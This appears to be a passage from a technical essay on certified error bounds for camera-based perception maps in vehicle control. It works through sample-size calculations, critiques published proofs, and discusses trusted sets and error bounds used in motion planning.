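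Resets make the samples independent, which simplifies the proof. For a stable closed loop, waiting long enough between samples has nearly the same effect. The number of steps in each run matters more in practice. The example vehicle has four state entries, so each run has four steps, and at ten steps a second the vehicle would have to reach a target up to 14 m away in 0.4 seconds. The theory allows this because it puts no limit on the inputs, but a real vehicle needs longer runs, which the proof also permits.

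Lemma 2 then gives a lower limit on the coverage. If T is large enough, then with probability at least 1−δ an image taken in the claimed square has

s(z) ≥ ½ √(T V_κ) · (γ/(r̄L_g))^(p/2),

where L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g and V_κ is the integral of the kernel over p non-negative coordinates. For p = 2 and the triangular kernel, V_κ = 1/3.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 1 combines these lemmas, with r̄ = √2·r. It assumes that:

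- the linear model of the vehicle is known and exact, the inputs can steer the vehicle to any state, and a sequence of position measurements determines the state;
- the image depends only on Cx, through the same function g in training and in operation;
- g and h have finite Lipschitz constants L_g and L_h with respect to d;
- label errors have zero mean, independent coordinates and a size of at most σ_η;
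- the kernel takes values between 0 and 1, has Lipschitz constant L_κ and is zero beyond γ;
- γ is at most L_g times what remains of the margin (√2 − 1)r after subtracting the miss distance;
- T is at least 8pV_κ⁻¹(√2·L_hL_g²)^p (r/γ)^p ln(T²/δ), and also exceeds a second threshold that is much lower in the example.

Then, with probability at least 1−δ, every image taken while ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r satisfies

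‖ĥ(z) − h(z)‖∞ ≤ γL_h + p^(3/2) σ_η T^(−1/4) (√2·L_g r/γ)^(p/4) (√ln(T²/δ) + 1).

For the example vehicle, r = 10 m, p = 2, all Lipschitz constants are 1, the kernel is triangular, γ = 0.5 m, σ_η = 0.1 m and δ = 0.05. Setting L_g = L_h = 1 means measuring image distance in metres and assuming it always equals the distance between positions, which is the best case for the theorem. The margin is 4.14 m, so the vehicle may miss its targets by up to 3.64 m.

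The condition on T becomes T ≥ 8 · 2 · 3 · 2 · 400 · ln(T²/0.05) = 38,400 · ln(20T²). T appears on both sides, so we solve by trial. The smallest solution is about 1.19 million, where the logarithm is 31.0. The second threshold is about 5,800. At ten seconds per run, collecting the data would take 138 days of continuous driving, and the light and scenery would have to stay the same throughout.

The approximation term is 0.5 m and the noise term is 2.83 · 0.1 · 0.0303 · 5.32 · 6.57 = 0.30 m, so the certified bound is 0.80 m.

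### How loose the result is

The proof in the appendix ends with √(p ln(T²/δ)) + 1, which is smaller than the theorem's p^(3/2)(√ln(T²/δ) + 1). Using the smaller expression reduces the noise term to 0.14 m and the bound to 0.64 m. These figures omit a factor of √2·V_κ^(−1/4), or 1.86 here, which appears in the proof but not in the theorem. Multiplying the noise term by this factor raises the bound to 0.77 m.

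The proof also contains an error in the treatment of label noise. It treats an error of at most σ_η as sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_η/2, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. But an error that is +0.1 m or −0.1 m with equal probability already has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the parameter has to be σ_η. This doubles most of the noise term and raises the bound to 1.00 m. (The corresponding formula by Baumann and colleagues has the factor of 2.)

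The proof loses more tightness than this in its coverage bound. The 1.19 million samples spread over the larger square give about 1,490 per square metre. An image in the claimed square has that many neighbours within half a metre on each axis, with an average weight of one third, so its expected coverage is 496. The proof of Lemma 2 establishes at least half of this, 248, but the lemma replaces 496 with its square root and states a lower bound of only 11. With a coverage of 248 and the corrected noise constant, the error bound is 0.61 m.

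| Calculation | Noise term | Total bound |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 as stated | 0.30 m | 0.80 m |
| Smaller expression from the appendix | 0.14 m | 0.64 m |
| Missing factor restored | 0.27 m | 0.77 m |
| Label noise also corrected | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| Coverage of 248 instead of 11 | 0.11 m | 0.61 m |

So 0.64 m and 0.80 m are both valid bounds for this example, although the published derivation does not quite justify either.

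In every row, the noise term is larger than the label noise, even though a weighted average of errors that are all at most 0.1 m is also at most 0.1 m. The bound γL_h + σ_η = 0.60 m therefore holds with certainty wherever the coverage isn't zero, even if the label errors don't average out. The only remaining requirement is that every part of the square has samples. If the square is divided into 1,600 half-metre cells, a random target from the larger square falls in a given cell with probability 1/3,200, so after 33,200 runs the probability that any cell is still empty is at most 1,600 · e^(−33,200/3,200), or about 5%. The same sampling plan thus certifies a smaller error with one thirty-sixth of the data. At this bandwidth, the theorem as stated does not improve on 0.60 m until T reaches about 150 million.

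Averaging helps when label errors are large compared with the accuracy required. If label errors could reach 2 m, the crude argument would give a bound of 2.5 m. With the corrected constant and the full coverage, 12 million samples would give about 1.2 m.

Even 0.60 m is far above the errors the estimator would make in this idealised case. Its neighbours lie evenly around the true position, so their displacements almost cancel. With 1.19 million samples, the standard deviation of each estimated coordinate is about 6 mm, a hundredth of the bound, so I would be reluctant to say the theorem describes performance at all.

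The proof also replaces one logarithm with a larger one, only because the larger one is easier to write. This step accounts for about 40% of the required sample count. Without it, the condition would require about 720,000 samples.

### Whether images satisfy the assumptions

The estimator runs without knowing L_h, but the bound can't be evaluated without it. Dean and Recht call L_h the one quantity in Lemma 1 that is difficult to measure. A developer can take pairs of training images and divide the distance between their positions by the distance between the images. The largest ratio gives only a lower limit on L_h, because the worst pair may be missing from the data, and the limit is rough because the labels are noisy. Underestimating L_h can make the minimum T look far too small. If L_h is 2 rather than an assumed 1, keeping the approximation term at 0.5 m requires γ = 0.25 m, and the minimum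 T rises from 1.19 million to about 23 million.

However, a weaker condition than a Lipschitz constant for the whole region is enough. The proof compares only images within γ of each other, so the approximation term requires only that any two such images come from positions at most b apart. Then b replaces γL_h. A developer can look for violations by searching the data for images this similar from positions more than b apart.

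Pixel distance is an awkward choice for d because it often doesn't grow in proportion to movement. Suppose a camera moves sideways past a sharp black edge on a white wall. Moving 4 cm changes four times as many pixels as moving 1 cm, but the distance only doubles because it is the square root of a sum over pixels. *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds* (Wakin, Donoho and colleagues, 2005) studies families of images made by shifting or rotating simple objects. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) summarises its result that, for sharp edges and small displacements, image distance behaves like the square root of the displacement. The ratio of image distance to displacement then grows without limit as the displacement shrinks, so no finite L_g exists.

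A real camera blurs each edge over at least a pixel, so L_g is finite but may be large. With p = 2, the condition on T contains L_g to the fourth power, so doubling L_g at the same L_h and γ multiplies the required number of samples by more than 16.

The opposite problem occurs at larger distances. In an example from the 2011 paper, a disc of radius R moves across a plain background. The image distance stops growing once the disc has moved 2R, because its old and new positions no longer overlap. This plateau is harmless if γ is below it, but if γ is above it, every training image counts as a neighbour and the estimate is drawn towards the average of all recorded positions.

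How pixel distance behaves outdoors has to be measured. *Quantifying navigational information* describes a survey that compared a panoramic reference image with images taken at 51 × 51 × 51 grid points, 10 or 20 cm apart, and recorded the root-mean-square pixel difference at each point. A developer could use a similar survey to choose γ, but would have to repeat it around many reference positions, because L_h depends on the worst of them.

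In their drone simulation, Dean and Recht used raw pixel distance with γ = 25,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 42 across an image's 360,000 values. A brightness change of 42 levels would then put an image farther than γ from an otherwise identical training image taken at the same spot. They also tried distances based on blurred images, edge filters and the features of a pretrained neural network, but saw no benefit. The theorem does not certify the maps in these simulations, because they chose γ for low error within the sampled area and collected the data on circles rather than with random targets.

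Another weakness is that Theorem 1 uses only the limit on the label noise. In the simulations, the noise followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 (20 cm), clipped at ±1 (20 m). The theorem therefore allows for errors a hundred times larger than the typical one.

### Bounds for other kinds of noise

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, prove bounds that use more of what is known about the noise. They study kernel ridge regression, which Dean and Recht also tried on their images, with an error map similar to that of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The method chooses a function that fits the labels while keeping a measure of its complexity small. That measure, the RKHS norm, comes from a kernel k(z, z′), which states how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other. (RKHS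 stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which the norm is finite.)

The estimate is again a weighted sum of the labels, with weights a_t(z) that may now be negative. For one coordinate h_j of the true perception map, the result has the form

|ĥ_j(z) − h_j(z)| ≤ B·u(z) + n(z) for all z in the domain, with probability at least 1−δ.

B is a known upper limit on the RKHS norm of h_j. The factor u(z) is the largest error that noise-free labels would leave at z for a function of norm 1, so it is small near the data and large far from them. The noise term n(z) depends on the type of noise. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then for a data set of fixed size

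n(z) = σ√(2 ln(4Z/δ)) · ‖a(z)‖₂ + Δ,

where ‖a(z)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Z is the number of grid points needed to put every input within a chosen distance of one of them, and Δ covers the change between grid points. The proof therefore follows the same plan as Lemma 4: bound the noise at finitely many points, then use smoothness to reach the others.

For bounded noise, Teutsch and colleagues give two formulas and take the smaller result. The first uses only the limit on the noise, and the second also uses its standard deviation. With the drone's label noise, 500 equally weighted labels, a multiplier √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) of 8 and Δ left out, the first gives a noise term of 7.2 m and the second gives 0.9 m. A normal distribution clipped symmetrically is still sub-Gaussian with the same parameter, so the sub-Gaussian formula also applies, and it gives 0.07 m.

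Other versions of the bound cover sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails, and noise for which only the variance is known. Knowing only the variance is rarely enough, because the noise term then grows with √Z instead of √ln Z. Another version allows correlated label errors, such as those from a satellite receiver, whose error can persist from one reading to the next. Strongly correlated errors cancel less, so the bound is larger.

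The new bound improves on earlier ones mainly by keeping the noise and the weights together. A widely used bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis separates them with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so it holds at all inputs without a grid. But it measures the effect of noise by the estimator's overall uncertainty, which is large in unexplored areas even though the noisy labels have little influence there. In tests with one to three input dimensions and up to 1,000 data points, the new bound gave a smaller total uncertainty than the thesis bound in every setting, and its advantage grew with the dimension. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% tighter than the new bound when data were scarce, but its noise multiplier grows with the square root of the number of data points, so it soon became looser as data were added.

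Teutsch and colleagues also tested the bounds in a simulated one-dimensional control task, where the controller had to find an input that satisfied a safety constraint despite the remaining uncertainty. The noise was chi-squared, which is sub-exponential. Using their sub-exponential bound, the controller found such an input at 71.6% of the test states after 1,000 data points. It never found one using the variance-only bound or Chowdhury and Gopalan's earlier bound for heavy-tailed noise.

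### What it would take to use these bounds on images

None of these tests involved images, for which the grid is a problem because an image with 360,000 values is a point in a space of 360,000 dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and every possible image must lie within distance 1 of a grid point, the general formula for Z gives a noise multiplier of about 2,800. But most arrays of pixels are not pictures of the square, and Teutsch and colleagues allow the grid to cover only the relevant inputs, which here are the images g(y) for positions y in the region. If moving by 1 m changes an image by at most 50,000 units of pixel distance, a grid of positions 40 micrometres apart is fine enough, and the multiplier falls to about 8. This requires a value for L_g, but a tenfold error in it would raise the multiplier only to about 8.4.

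The limit B is harder to obtain. Each coordinate of h must belong to the function space of the chosen kernel, and its norm cannot be determined from a set of images. Images can show that a proposed B is too small, but not that it is large enough. For the common Gaussian kernel, a function of norm B never exceeds B in absolute value, so B must be at least 10 m in the example square. It could be far larger if small changes in the image correspond to large changes in position. Teutsch and colleagues list a wrong kernel or B among the method's limitations. Baumann and colleagues argue that a limit on a Lipschitz constant is more intuitive than one on an RKHS norm, though they also assume that the limit is known. *VISION-SLS* needs neither limit because it checks its bound by counting held-out errors, but this check does not prove that the bound holds for every image.

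The 2026 theorem treats the inputs as fixed, so label errors must not influence which images enter the data set. In a single long run under feedback, the errors would affect the choice of images, because each label helps steer the vehicle to its next position. Dean and Recht's resets remove this problem because each run contributes only its last image, whose label error comes too late to affect the steering.

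Computation also limits how many images kernel ridge regression can use. In its basic form, the method uses a matrix with one row and one column per training image. For 1.19 million images, storing this matrix in double precision would take about 11 terabytes. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator needs no such matrix, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of images.

Finally, B·u(z) + n(z) depends on the image. A vehicle can compute it when the image arrives, and slow down or stop if it is too large. To guarantee a single ε for the whole square before deployment, a developer also needs an upper bound on this expression at positions where no image was taken. Proving that bound requires a sampling argument like Lemma 2, adapted to the weights of kernel ridge regression.

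## How much data a uniform bound needs

Under the sampling theorem's bound, halving the certified error takes about 64 times as many images if the camera reveals a planar position, and 1,024 times as many if it reveals a full pose (three coordinates and three angles). A repaired proof lowers these factors to 16 and 256. The number of images must still grow exponentially with p unless the developer knows more about the map than how fast it can vary.

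### The rate implied by the theorem

Let A stand for everything in the theorem's noise term except γ and T, with the slowly growing logarithm treated as constant. The bound is then

ε(γ) = L_h γ + A T^(−1/4) γ^(−p/4).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ^((p+4)/4) = (pA/(4L_h)) T^(−1/4),

so the best bandwidth is proportional to T^(−1/(p+4)). At that bandwidth the noise term is 4/p times the approximation term, so the whole bound falls at the same rate. Dean and Recht obtain the same exponent for the tracking cost of their controller. Halving ε therefore takes 2^(p+4) times the data.

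In the example square, the rate applies only above about 15 million images. Below that, the theorem's condition on T determines how small γ can be. The bound falls from 0.80 m at 1.19 million images to 0.46 m at about 15 million. Halving that to 0.23 m takes about 1.4 billion images, because the growing logarithm raises the required increase in data from a factor of 64 to about 94. At ten seconds per run, that is 440 years of driving.

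### The cost of the square root

Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that the best possible sup-norm error for a once-differentiable function of p variables falls as (ln T/T)^(1/(p+2)). Jiang (2017) showed in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* that averaging over the k nearest neighbours matches this rate on finite data sets, up to logarithmic factors. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator is closely related, so it should achieve the same rate.

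The gap between p + 4 and p + 2 comes from the square root in the coverage lemma. If the coverage is kept at the ½TV_κ(γ/(r̄L_g))^p that the proof establishes, the noise term is proportional to T^(−1/2)γ^(−p/2), and minimising over γ gives T^(−1/(p+2)). The rest of the proof still holds, because higher coverage only reduces the number of reference images needed. With this fix and the corrected noise constant, a bound of 0.23 m requires about 23 million images.

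Even this is far more than necessary if the labels are good. With γ = 0.13 m, the cruder bound γL_h + σ_η, which doesn't rely on averaging, is 0.23 m once every 13 cm cell contains an image, which takes about 620,000 random targets.

| Argument | Error falls as | Data to halve it: p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 6 | Images for 0.23 m in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | T^(−1/(p+4)) | 64 times | 128 times | 1,024 times | 1.4 billion |
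| Without the square root | T^(−1/(p+2)) | 16 times | 32 times | 256 times | 23 million |
| Without averaging label errors | T^(−1/p), down to σ_η | 4 times | 8 times | 64 times | 620,000 |

The factors in the last row apply to the part of the error above σ_η. All factors leave out logarithms.

Smoothness also reduces the data needed. For a function with s derivatives, Stone's exponent is s/(2s + p), so with two derivatives, halving the error for a six-dimensional pose takes 32 times the data instead of 256. The term γL_h uses only a limit on the slope, so the developer would have to justify the extra smoothness and use an estimator that exploits it.

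### What no algorithm can guarantee

A neural network might seem to escape these rates, because small networks can approximate many complicated functions. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, show that this is not enough. They consider functions of d inputs that ReLU networks approximate well. (Such networks alternate linear maps with the function max(0, x).) For every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of the function everywhere. An algorithm sees m exact values of the function and has to reconstruct it. The best error it can guarantee falls as m to the power −β, where

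β = (1/d) · α/(θℓ + ⌊ℓ/2⌋ + α).

Here ℓ ≥ 3 is the maximum number of layers, and the weights may grow as n^θ. The exponent never exceeds 1/d. So if we know only that networks approximate the function well, a sup-norm error of ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, however large α is. With four layers, θ = 0 and α = 2, it takes on the order of ε^(−2d) samples. If the number of layers is unlimited, no positive exponent is possible.

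The exponent can be much better for mean-square error, where some algorithms approach 1/2 as α grows, whatever the number of inputs. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) connects the two cases by showing that the exponent is at most 1/q + 1/d when errors are raised to the power q before averaging. Raising q gives more weight to the largest errors and lowers this bound, which approaches 1/d in the sup-norm limit.

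These results concern rates and don't say how many samples a given task needs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, supply numbers. Suppose the unknown function may be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of up to 3d neurons and weights of at most c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere in the unit cube, any algorithm needs at least

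2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. With d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, that is about 10^160.

The proof divides the cube into more cells than there are samples, so at least one cell contains no sample. A network that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike in that cell produces the same samples as the zero function. No algorithm can tell the two apart from the samples, so its error on one of them is at least half the spike's height. Extra layers and larger weights allow taller spikes, which is why both appear in the formula.

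The function's steepness affects the number of samples needed as much as its dimension does. With two inputs and the same layers and weights, the formula still requires 4 trillion samples. If the developer knows that the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a 512 by 512 grid of about 262,000 samples is enough.

Both lower bounds hold even when samples are free of noise and the algorithm may choose them at random. Berner and colleagues' bound also holds when the algorithm chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones, so adaptive sampling alone doesn't avoid the problem. Both bounds show that every algorithm does badly on at least one function in the class, but they leave open whether it does badly on typical ones. When Berner and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks, the error did concentrate at spikes between samples. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error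 was seven times the root-mean-square error.

Both results also count errors over the whole d-dimensional cube. A uniform claim about the example square covers only the images the vehicle can take there, so the relevant exponent is p = 2. The spike argument still applies to the square, since an error can go undetected in an unvisited patch, and it gives the T^(−1/p) rate in the last row of the table.

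### Smooth networks

Most engineers train networks by least squares. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the largest error of ReLU networks trained this way can fall as slowly as T^(−1/(d+1)), even if the true function is very smooth, the inputs are evenly spread and the noise is bounded. With five or more inputs, the same networks can still achieve the best possible rate for mean-square error. The likely reason is that ReLU networks have kinks. A small mean-square error rules out a large error peak only if the function can't bend sharply enough to form a narrow one.

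Networks with smooth activations, such as SiLU and GELU, can do better if the true function is a composition of simpler ones. Let ρ be the smallest ratio, over these simpler functions, of the number of derivatives to the number of inputs. For light-tailed noise, the guaranteed exponent is 0.99ρ/(2ρ + 2), which doesn't depend on d. If the simpler functions are twice differentiable and have two inputs each, ρ = 1 and halving the error takes about 17 times the data. The ReLU lower bound implies a factor of 128 when the true function has six inputs but only 8 when it has two, so the theorem shows no clear advantage for a planar localiser.

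Ding and colleagues also ran simulations with eight inputs and up to 2,048 samples. With moderately heavy-tailed noise and a middle setting of their robust loss function, the measured sup-norm exponent was 0.24 for ReLU networks, 0.35 for SiLU networks and 0.50 for SiLU networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. An exponent of 0.50 means that four times the data halves the error. But the improvement from 0.35 to 0.50 comes from the residual connections, for which the theory predicts no better rate. The researchers also estimated each largest error from 10,000 random points, so they could easily have missed narrow peaks. In eight dimensions, a grid of that size has only about three points per axis.

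The theorem can't yet certify an image-based map. It assumes that the inputs fill the cube, which camera images do not, and that training finds the best network in a class with limited derivatives. Its constants are also unspecified, so it gives a rate but no value of ε.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Each quantity removed from the measured part of the state lowers p by one. A vehicle with a panoramic camera and a compass could rotate every image to face north, which would bring p back from 3 to 2 but add an error from the compass.

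If engineers know the form of the map from geometry and only a few parameters are missing, the error falls roughly as T^(−1/2), where T is the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times the data. A bound on the average error then also limits the largest error. For a linear function of two inputs spread evenly over the unit square, an inequality given by Ding and colleagues implies that the largest error is at most 4.9 times the root-mean-square error. Camera geometry is more complicated, and it helps only if the software recognises landmarks correctly. In Dean and Recht's drone simulation, a geometric method had very small errors at many positions but large ones where it failed to match image features.

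Claiming a smaller region reduces the number of images needed. At a fixed ε, this number is proportional to r^p, so halving the radius of the example square divides it by 4. Dean and Recht's corollary appears to give a factor of 64, but only because it simplifies the formula by replacing a fractional power of the radius with the radius itself.

**Sampling unevenly** can reduce the number of images needed. Suppose L_h is four times as large in a tenth of the square, such as beside a blank wall. Sampling the whole square at the density needed there takes 16 times as many images as if L_h were at its lower value everywhere, while using that density only beside the wall takes 2.5 times as many. Dean and Recht suggest this kind of sampling as future work, but the developer has to know in advance where the map is steep. Jiang's bound adapts to the function's variation near each point, but it uses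 the lowest sampling density in the region, so an unevenly sampled region needs a separate calculation for each part.

**Comparing images by the outputs of a pretrained network** can reduce the product L_gL_h, which can't be less than 1. The vehicle still moves in two dimensions, so p doesn't change, and lowering the product from 4 to 2 cuts the number of cells to cover by a factor of 4. Dean and Recht found no benefit, but they tested a single simulated scene without changes in weather.

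Using features also helps when a proof depends on the length of the input. Jiang shows that the exponent depends only on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, but the theorem requires the number of neighbours, k, to grow with the number of input values. At δ = 0.05, it requires more than 40 billion neighbours for an image with 360,000 values and more than 40 million for a vector of 512 features.

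**Accept a weaker guarantee.** The number of runs needed for a conformal bound depends on α and δ and not on p.

### Deciding whether a proof is affordable

The following estimate uses the simplest argument, which involves no averaging. The numbers are for the example vehicle with L_gL_h = 1.

1. Take the largest error the controller can tolerate and subtract the limit on label error. With 0.5 m and 0.1 m, this leaves 0.4 m. If nothing is left, label errors have to average out and the T^(−1/(p+2)) rate applies.
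2. List everything that changes the image and may vary within the region. The length of the list is p.
3. Divide the remaining error by L_gL_h to get the cell width, and count the cells. Here there are 50 × 50 = 2,500.
4. Convert the cells into driving time. Random targets would take about 54,000 runs, or six days. But this argument doesn't need random targets, so the vehicle can simply sweep the square in 50 parallel lines 0.4 m apart. At 1 m/s and ten images a second, that takes 17 minutes and leaves nearly 0.2 m for steering errors.
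5. Add the other dimensions. If a 5° turn counts as one step, covering every heading takes 72 sweeps, or 20 hours. A drone that also varies its height over 20 steps and its pitch and roll over 8 steps each needs 92,160 sweeps, or 2.9 years.
6. Repeat the calculation with L_gL_h doubled, because estimates from data give only a lower limit. The planar sweep now takes 33 minutes and the drone's takes 93 years.
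7. Compare the result with how long the light and scenery stay the same. If the sweep takes longer, reduce p or the region and recalculate. If it still takes too long, calibrate a bound on whole runs instead.

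## Bounding the error of a trained network near its training data

The sampling plans above let the developer choose the map and where to take the training images. Often, though, the network has already been trained on images from a few routes, and the developer wants to know where to trust it. Any answer depends on an assumption about images that were never taken.

### The trusted set

Dean and colleagues assume that the error changes slowly near each training point. Let e(x) = ĥ(g(Cx)) − Cx be the perception error with its sign, so that err(x) = ‖e(x)‖∞. The error has a slope bound S within a distance ρ of the training point x_d if

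‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖ ≤ S‖x − x_d‖ for every x within ρ of x_d.

Dean and colleagues measure distance in the full state because they allow the image to depend on velocity as well as position. For the example vehicle, only position affects the image, so the distances below are between positions, in metres.

The slope bound S limits the change only between x_d and points near it, whereas a Lipschitz constant would limit the change between any two points near x_d. S also describes the network's error, not the true map. A network that always returned the centre of the square would have S = 1, because its error would change by a metre for every metre the vehicle moved. If its estimate instead moved 0.8 metres in the same direction as the vehicle for every metre travelled, S would be 0.2. Better training can therefore reduce S, but it cannot change L_h.

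For a tolerance ε (γ in the paper), the trusted set consists of every state x that has some training point x_d within ρ for which

‖e(x_d)‖ + S‖x − x_d‖ ≤ ε.

Lemma 3.1 states that the perception error is at most ε everywhere in this set. Since e(x) = e(x_d) + (e(x) − e(x_d)), the triangle inequality gives ‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x_d)‖ + ‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖. The slope bound limits the last term to S‖x − x_d‖, and by the definition of the set, ‖e(x_d)‖ + S‖x − x_d‖ is at most ε.

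Suppose the example network has an error of 0.05 m at its training points, a slope bound of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.15 m. The trusted radius is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.5 m, provided that the slope bound holds at least that far out. In the largest-coordinate norm, this is a 1 m by 1 m square around each training point. One training point per square metre, 400 in all, would extend the bound over the whole area. Images from a single straight route would cover only a strip 1 m wide. A training point with an error of 0.12 m has a trusted radius of 15 cm, and one with an error above 0.15 m has no trusted region.

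The lemma doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stays inside the set, so Dean and colleagues, and later *VISION-SLS*, design a controller around the error bound to keep it there.

### Measuring the slope

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues take more images at known, densely spaced positions around each training point. For each new image, they divide the change in error by the distance from x_d, and they use the largest ratio as the estimate Ŝ.

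The steepest direction may lie between the samples, so Proposition 3.2 adds a margin. It assumes that every point in the neighbourhood is within c of a sample, that the error has a Lipschitz constant L there, and that the steepest slope occurs at a point x* at least τ away from x_d. Then

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + c/τ) + Lc/τ.

For the proof, let x′ be a sample within c of x*. The error changes by at most Ŝ‖x′ − x_d‖ ≤ Ŝ(‖x* − x_d‖ + c) between x_d and x′, and by at most Lc between x′ and x*. Adding these bounds and dividing by ‖x* − x_d‖ ≥ τ gives the result.

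With Ŝ = 0.2, c = 2 cm, τ = 10 cm and L = 0.5, the corrected slope is 0.34, and the trusted radius shrinks from 50 cm to 29 cm. Covering the neighbourhood this densely takes 25 × 25 = 625 samples for each training point, or 250,000 for the whole square.

With that much data, the developer can get a tighter error bound without using the slope. Every sample within 50 cm of a training point has an error of at most 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.15 m, and every other position is within 2 cm of a sample. The same Lipschitz constant therefore limits the error to 0.16 m throughout, whereas the corrected slope gives 0.22 m at a distance of 50 cm. The slope estimate reduces the data needed only if the developer measures it around a few training points and assumes that it also holds around the others.

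The condition on τ fails if the error rises steeply near the training point and then levels off. This does little harm if L is correct, because the error can then rise by at most 5 cm within 10 cm of the point. Label noise is a bigger problem. If each recorded position may be wrong by 1 cm, the measured change in error may be wrong by 2 cm. At a distance of 5 cm, this alone can shift the ratio by about 0.4, twice the slope in the example.

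The correction also depends on L, which the procedure does not measure. Dean and colleagues note that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires several further smoothness assumptions. Near an occlusion edge, there may be no such constant. For example, if moving a few centimetres past the corner of a parked van hides a landmark and makes the estimate jump by 0.3 m, no finite L can bound that change. A slope bound still exists, because a jump of 0.3 m at a distance of 0.3 m from the training point adds at most 1 to the slope. The larger S would shrink the trusted radius enough to exclude the corner, but only if a sample lands beyond the corner.

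A developer can look for such jumps by comparing neighbouring samples. As the samples get denser, the ratio of error change to distance levels off where the error is smooth, but doubles across a jump each time the spacing halves. This test can miss a small fault. If the network fails in a patch 10 cm wide and the samples form a grid with 20 cm spacing, the grid misses the patch three times out of four.

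Dean and colleagues plotted error against distance to the nearest training point for three maps: a linear map on synthetic images, a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and a visual odometry system that matches image features against about 200 reference images. All three plots were consistent with a slope bound at the states they tested. The researchers concede that visual odometry may not be smooth when matching fails, but infer from the safe behaviour of their robust controller that no such failure occurred. A wrong match would break the pattern in the plot, appearing as an isolated point far above the others, possibly very close to a training point.

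### Error bounds for motion planning

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, use similar bounds to decide which paths a robot may take. Their perception map receives the image together with a known description of the surroundings, such as the positions of obstacles. L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the size of the perception error with respect to the state and this description. They offer three bounds:

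- The **constant bound** is one number for the whole domain that the training data cover. It is loose if the error has a spike anywhere.
- The **distance bound** takes the training point that gives the smallest value of training error plus L_p times its distance from the planned state. It then adds L_p·D, where D is the farthest the robot may stray from the plan.
- The **buffered bound** takes the largest training error among the points within the robot's possible deviation and adds L_p·R. The dispersion R is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the domain without containing a training point.

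Suppose L_p = 0.2, every training error is 0.05 m, the plan passes 0.1 m from the nearest training point, and R = 0.3 m. The distance bound is then 0.07 + 0.2D, and the buffered bound is 0.11 m for any D. The distance bound is tighter while the robot stays within 0.2 m of its plan.

The proof of the buffered bound wrongly assumes that every state in the robot's range lies within R of a training point that is also in the range. The definition of R does not ensure this. For example, suppose a robot on a line may be anywhere between 0 and 1 m, with training images at 0 and 1.02 m and none in between, so that R = 0.51 m. Suppose also that the error is 0.05 m at the first image and grows by 0.2 m per metre. Only the first image lies within the robot's range, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.51 = 0.152 m, but the error at 1 m is 0.25 m. Including training points just outside the range would repair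 the proof. In the one experiment that used this bound, L_p was only 0.024, so the mistake probably made little difference.

### Estimating a maximum from samples

All three bounds depend on unknown constants. Chou and colleagues estimate them from separate validation data using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. To estimate a Lipschitz constant, they draw many batches of pairs of points, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima. They then use the estimated limit, plus a margin for the chosen confidence level, as the constant.

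Chou and colleagues state that this confidence holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. With finite data, a narrow spike may not show up in the batch maxima. If one pair in a million reveals the spike and the developer draws 100,000 pairs, the chance of missing it is 90%, and the distribution may still appear to fit very well.

A conformal bound on the slopes would hold with finitely many samples, but it would cover a typical new pair, not the steepest one.

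The confidence that every constant is large enough also falls as more constants are estimated. If the samples for each constant are independent, this joint confidence is at least the product of the individual confidences, so three constants at 95% give 86% and four give 81%. If one validation set is used for all of them, the samples are not independent, and the union bound gives at least 85% and 80%. These figures are confidence levels over the data, like 1−δ, and they require infinitely many samples, as the individual confidences do.

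### Planning with the bound

Before accepting a path, the planner needs a bound on how far the robot might drift from it. Chou and colleagues compute two tubes. The tracking tube contains every state the robot could reach while following the plan, and the estimation tube bounds how far the state estimate could be from the true state. The controller narrows the tracking tube at a rate λ_c, while estimation errors widen it. The observer, a filter that combines successive perception outputs with the model of the robot, narrows the estimation tube at a rate λ_e, while perception errors, image noise and disturbances widen it. The image noise term is the size of the noise multiplied by the network's own Lipschitz constant.

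The distance bound creates a loop, because a wider tracking tube raises the perception bound, which widens the estimation tube, which widens the tracking tube again. The widths stay bounded if the product of the two coupling factors is less than λ_cλ_e.

The planner builds a tree of possible motions from the start:

1. Pick a state already in the tree, a random control input and a duration, and compute the resulting motion.
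2. Compute both tubes along it.
3. Reject the motion if the tracking tube touches an obstacle or leaves the domain of the training data or the controller. Also reject it if the estimate could leave the domain where the observer and controller work, or if either tube becomes too wide for the estimated constants.
4. Otherwise, add the motion to the tree, and stop when the tracking tube fits inside the goal.

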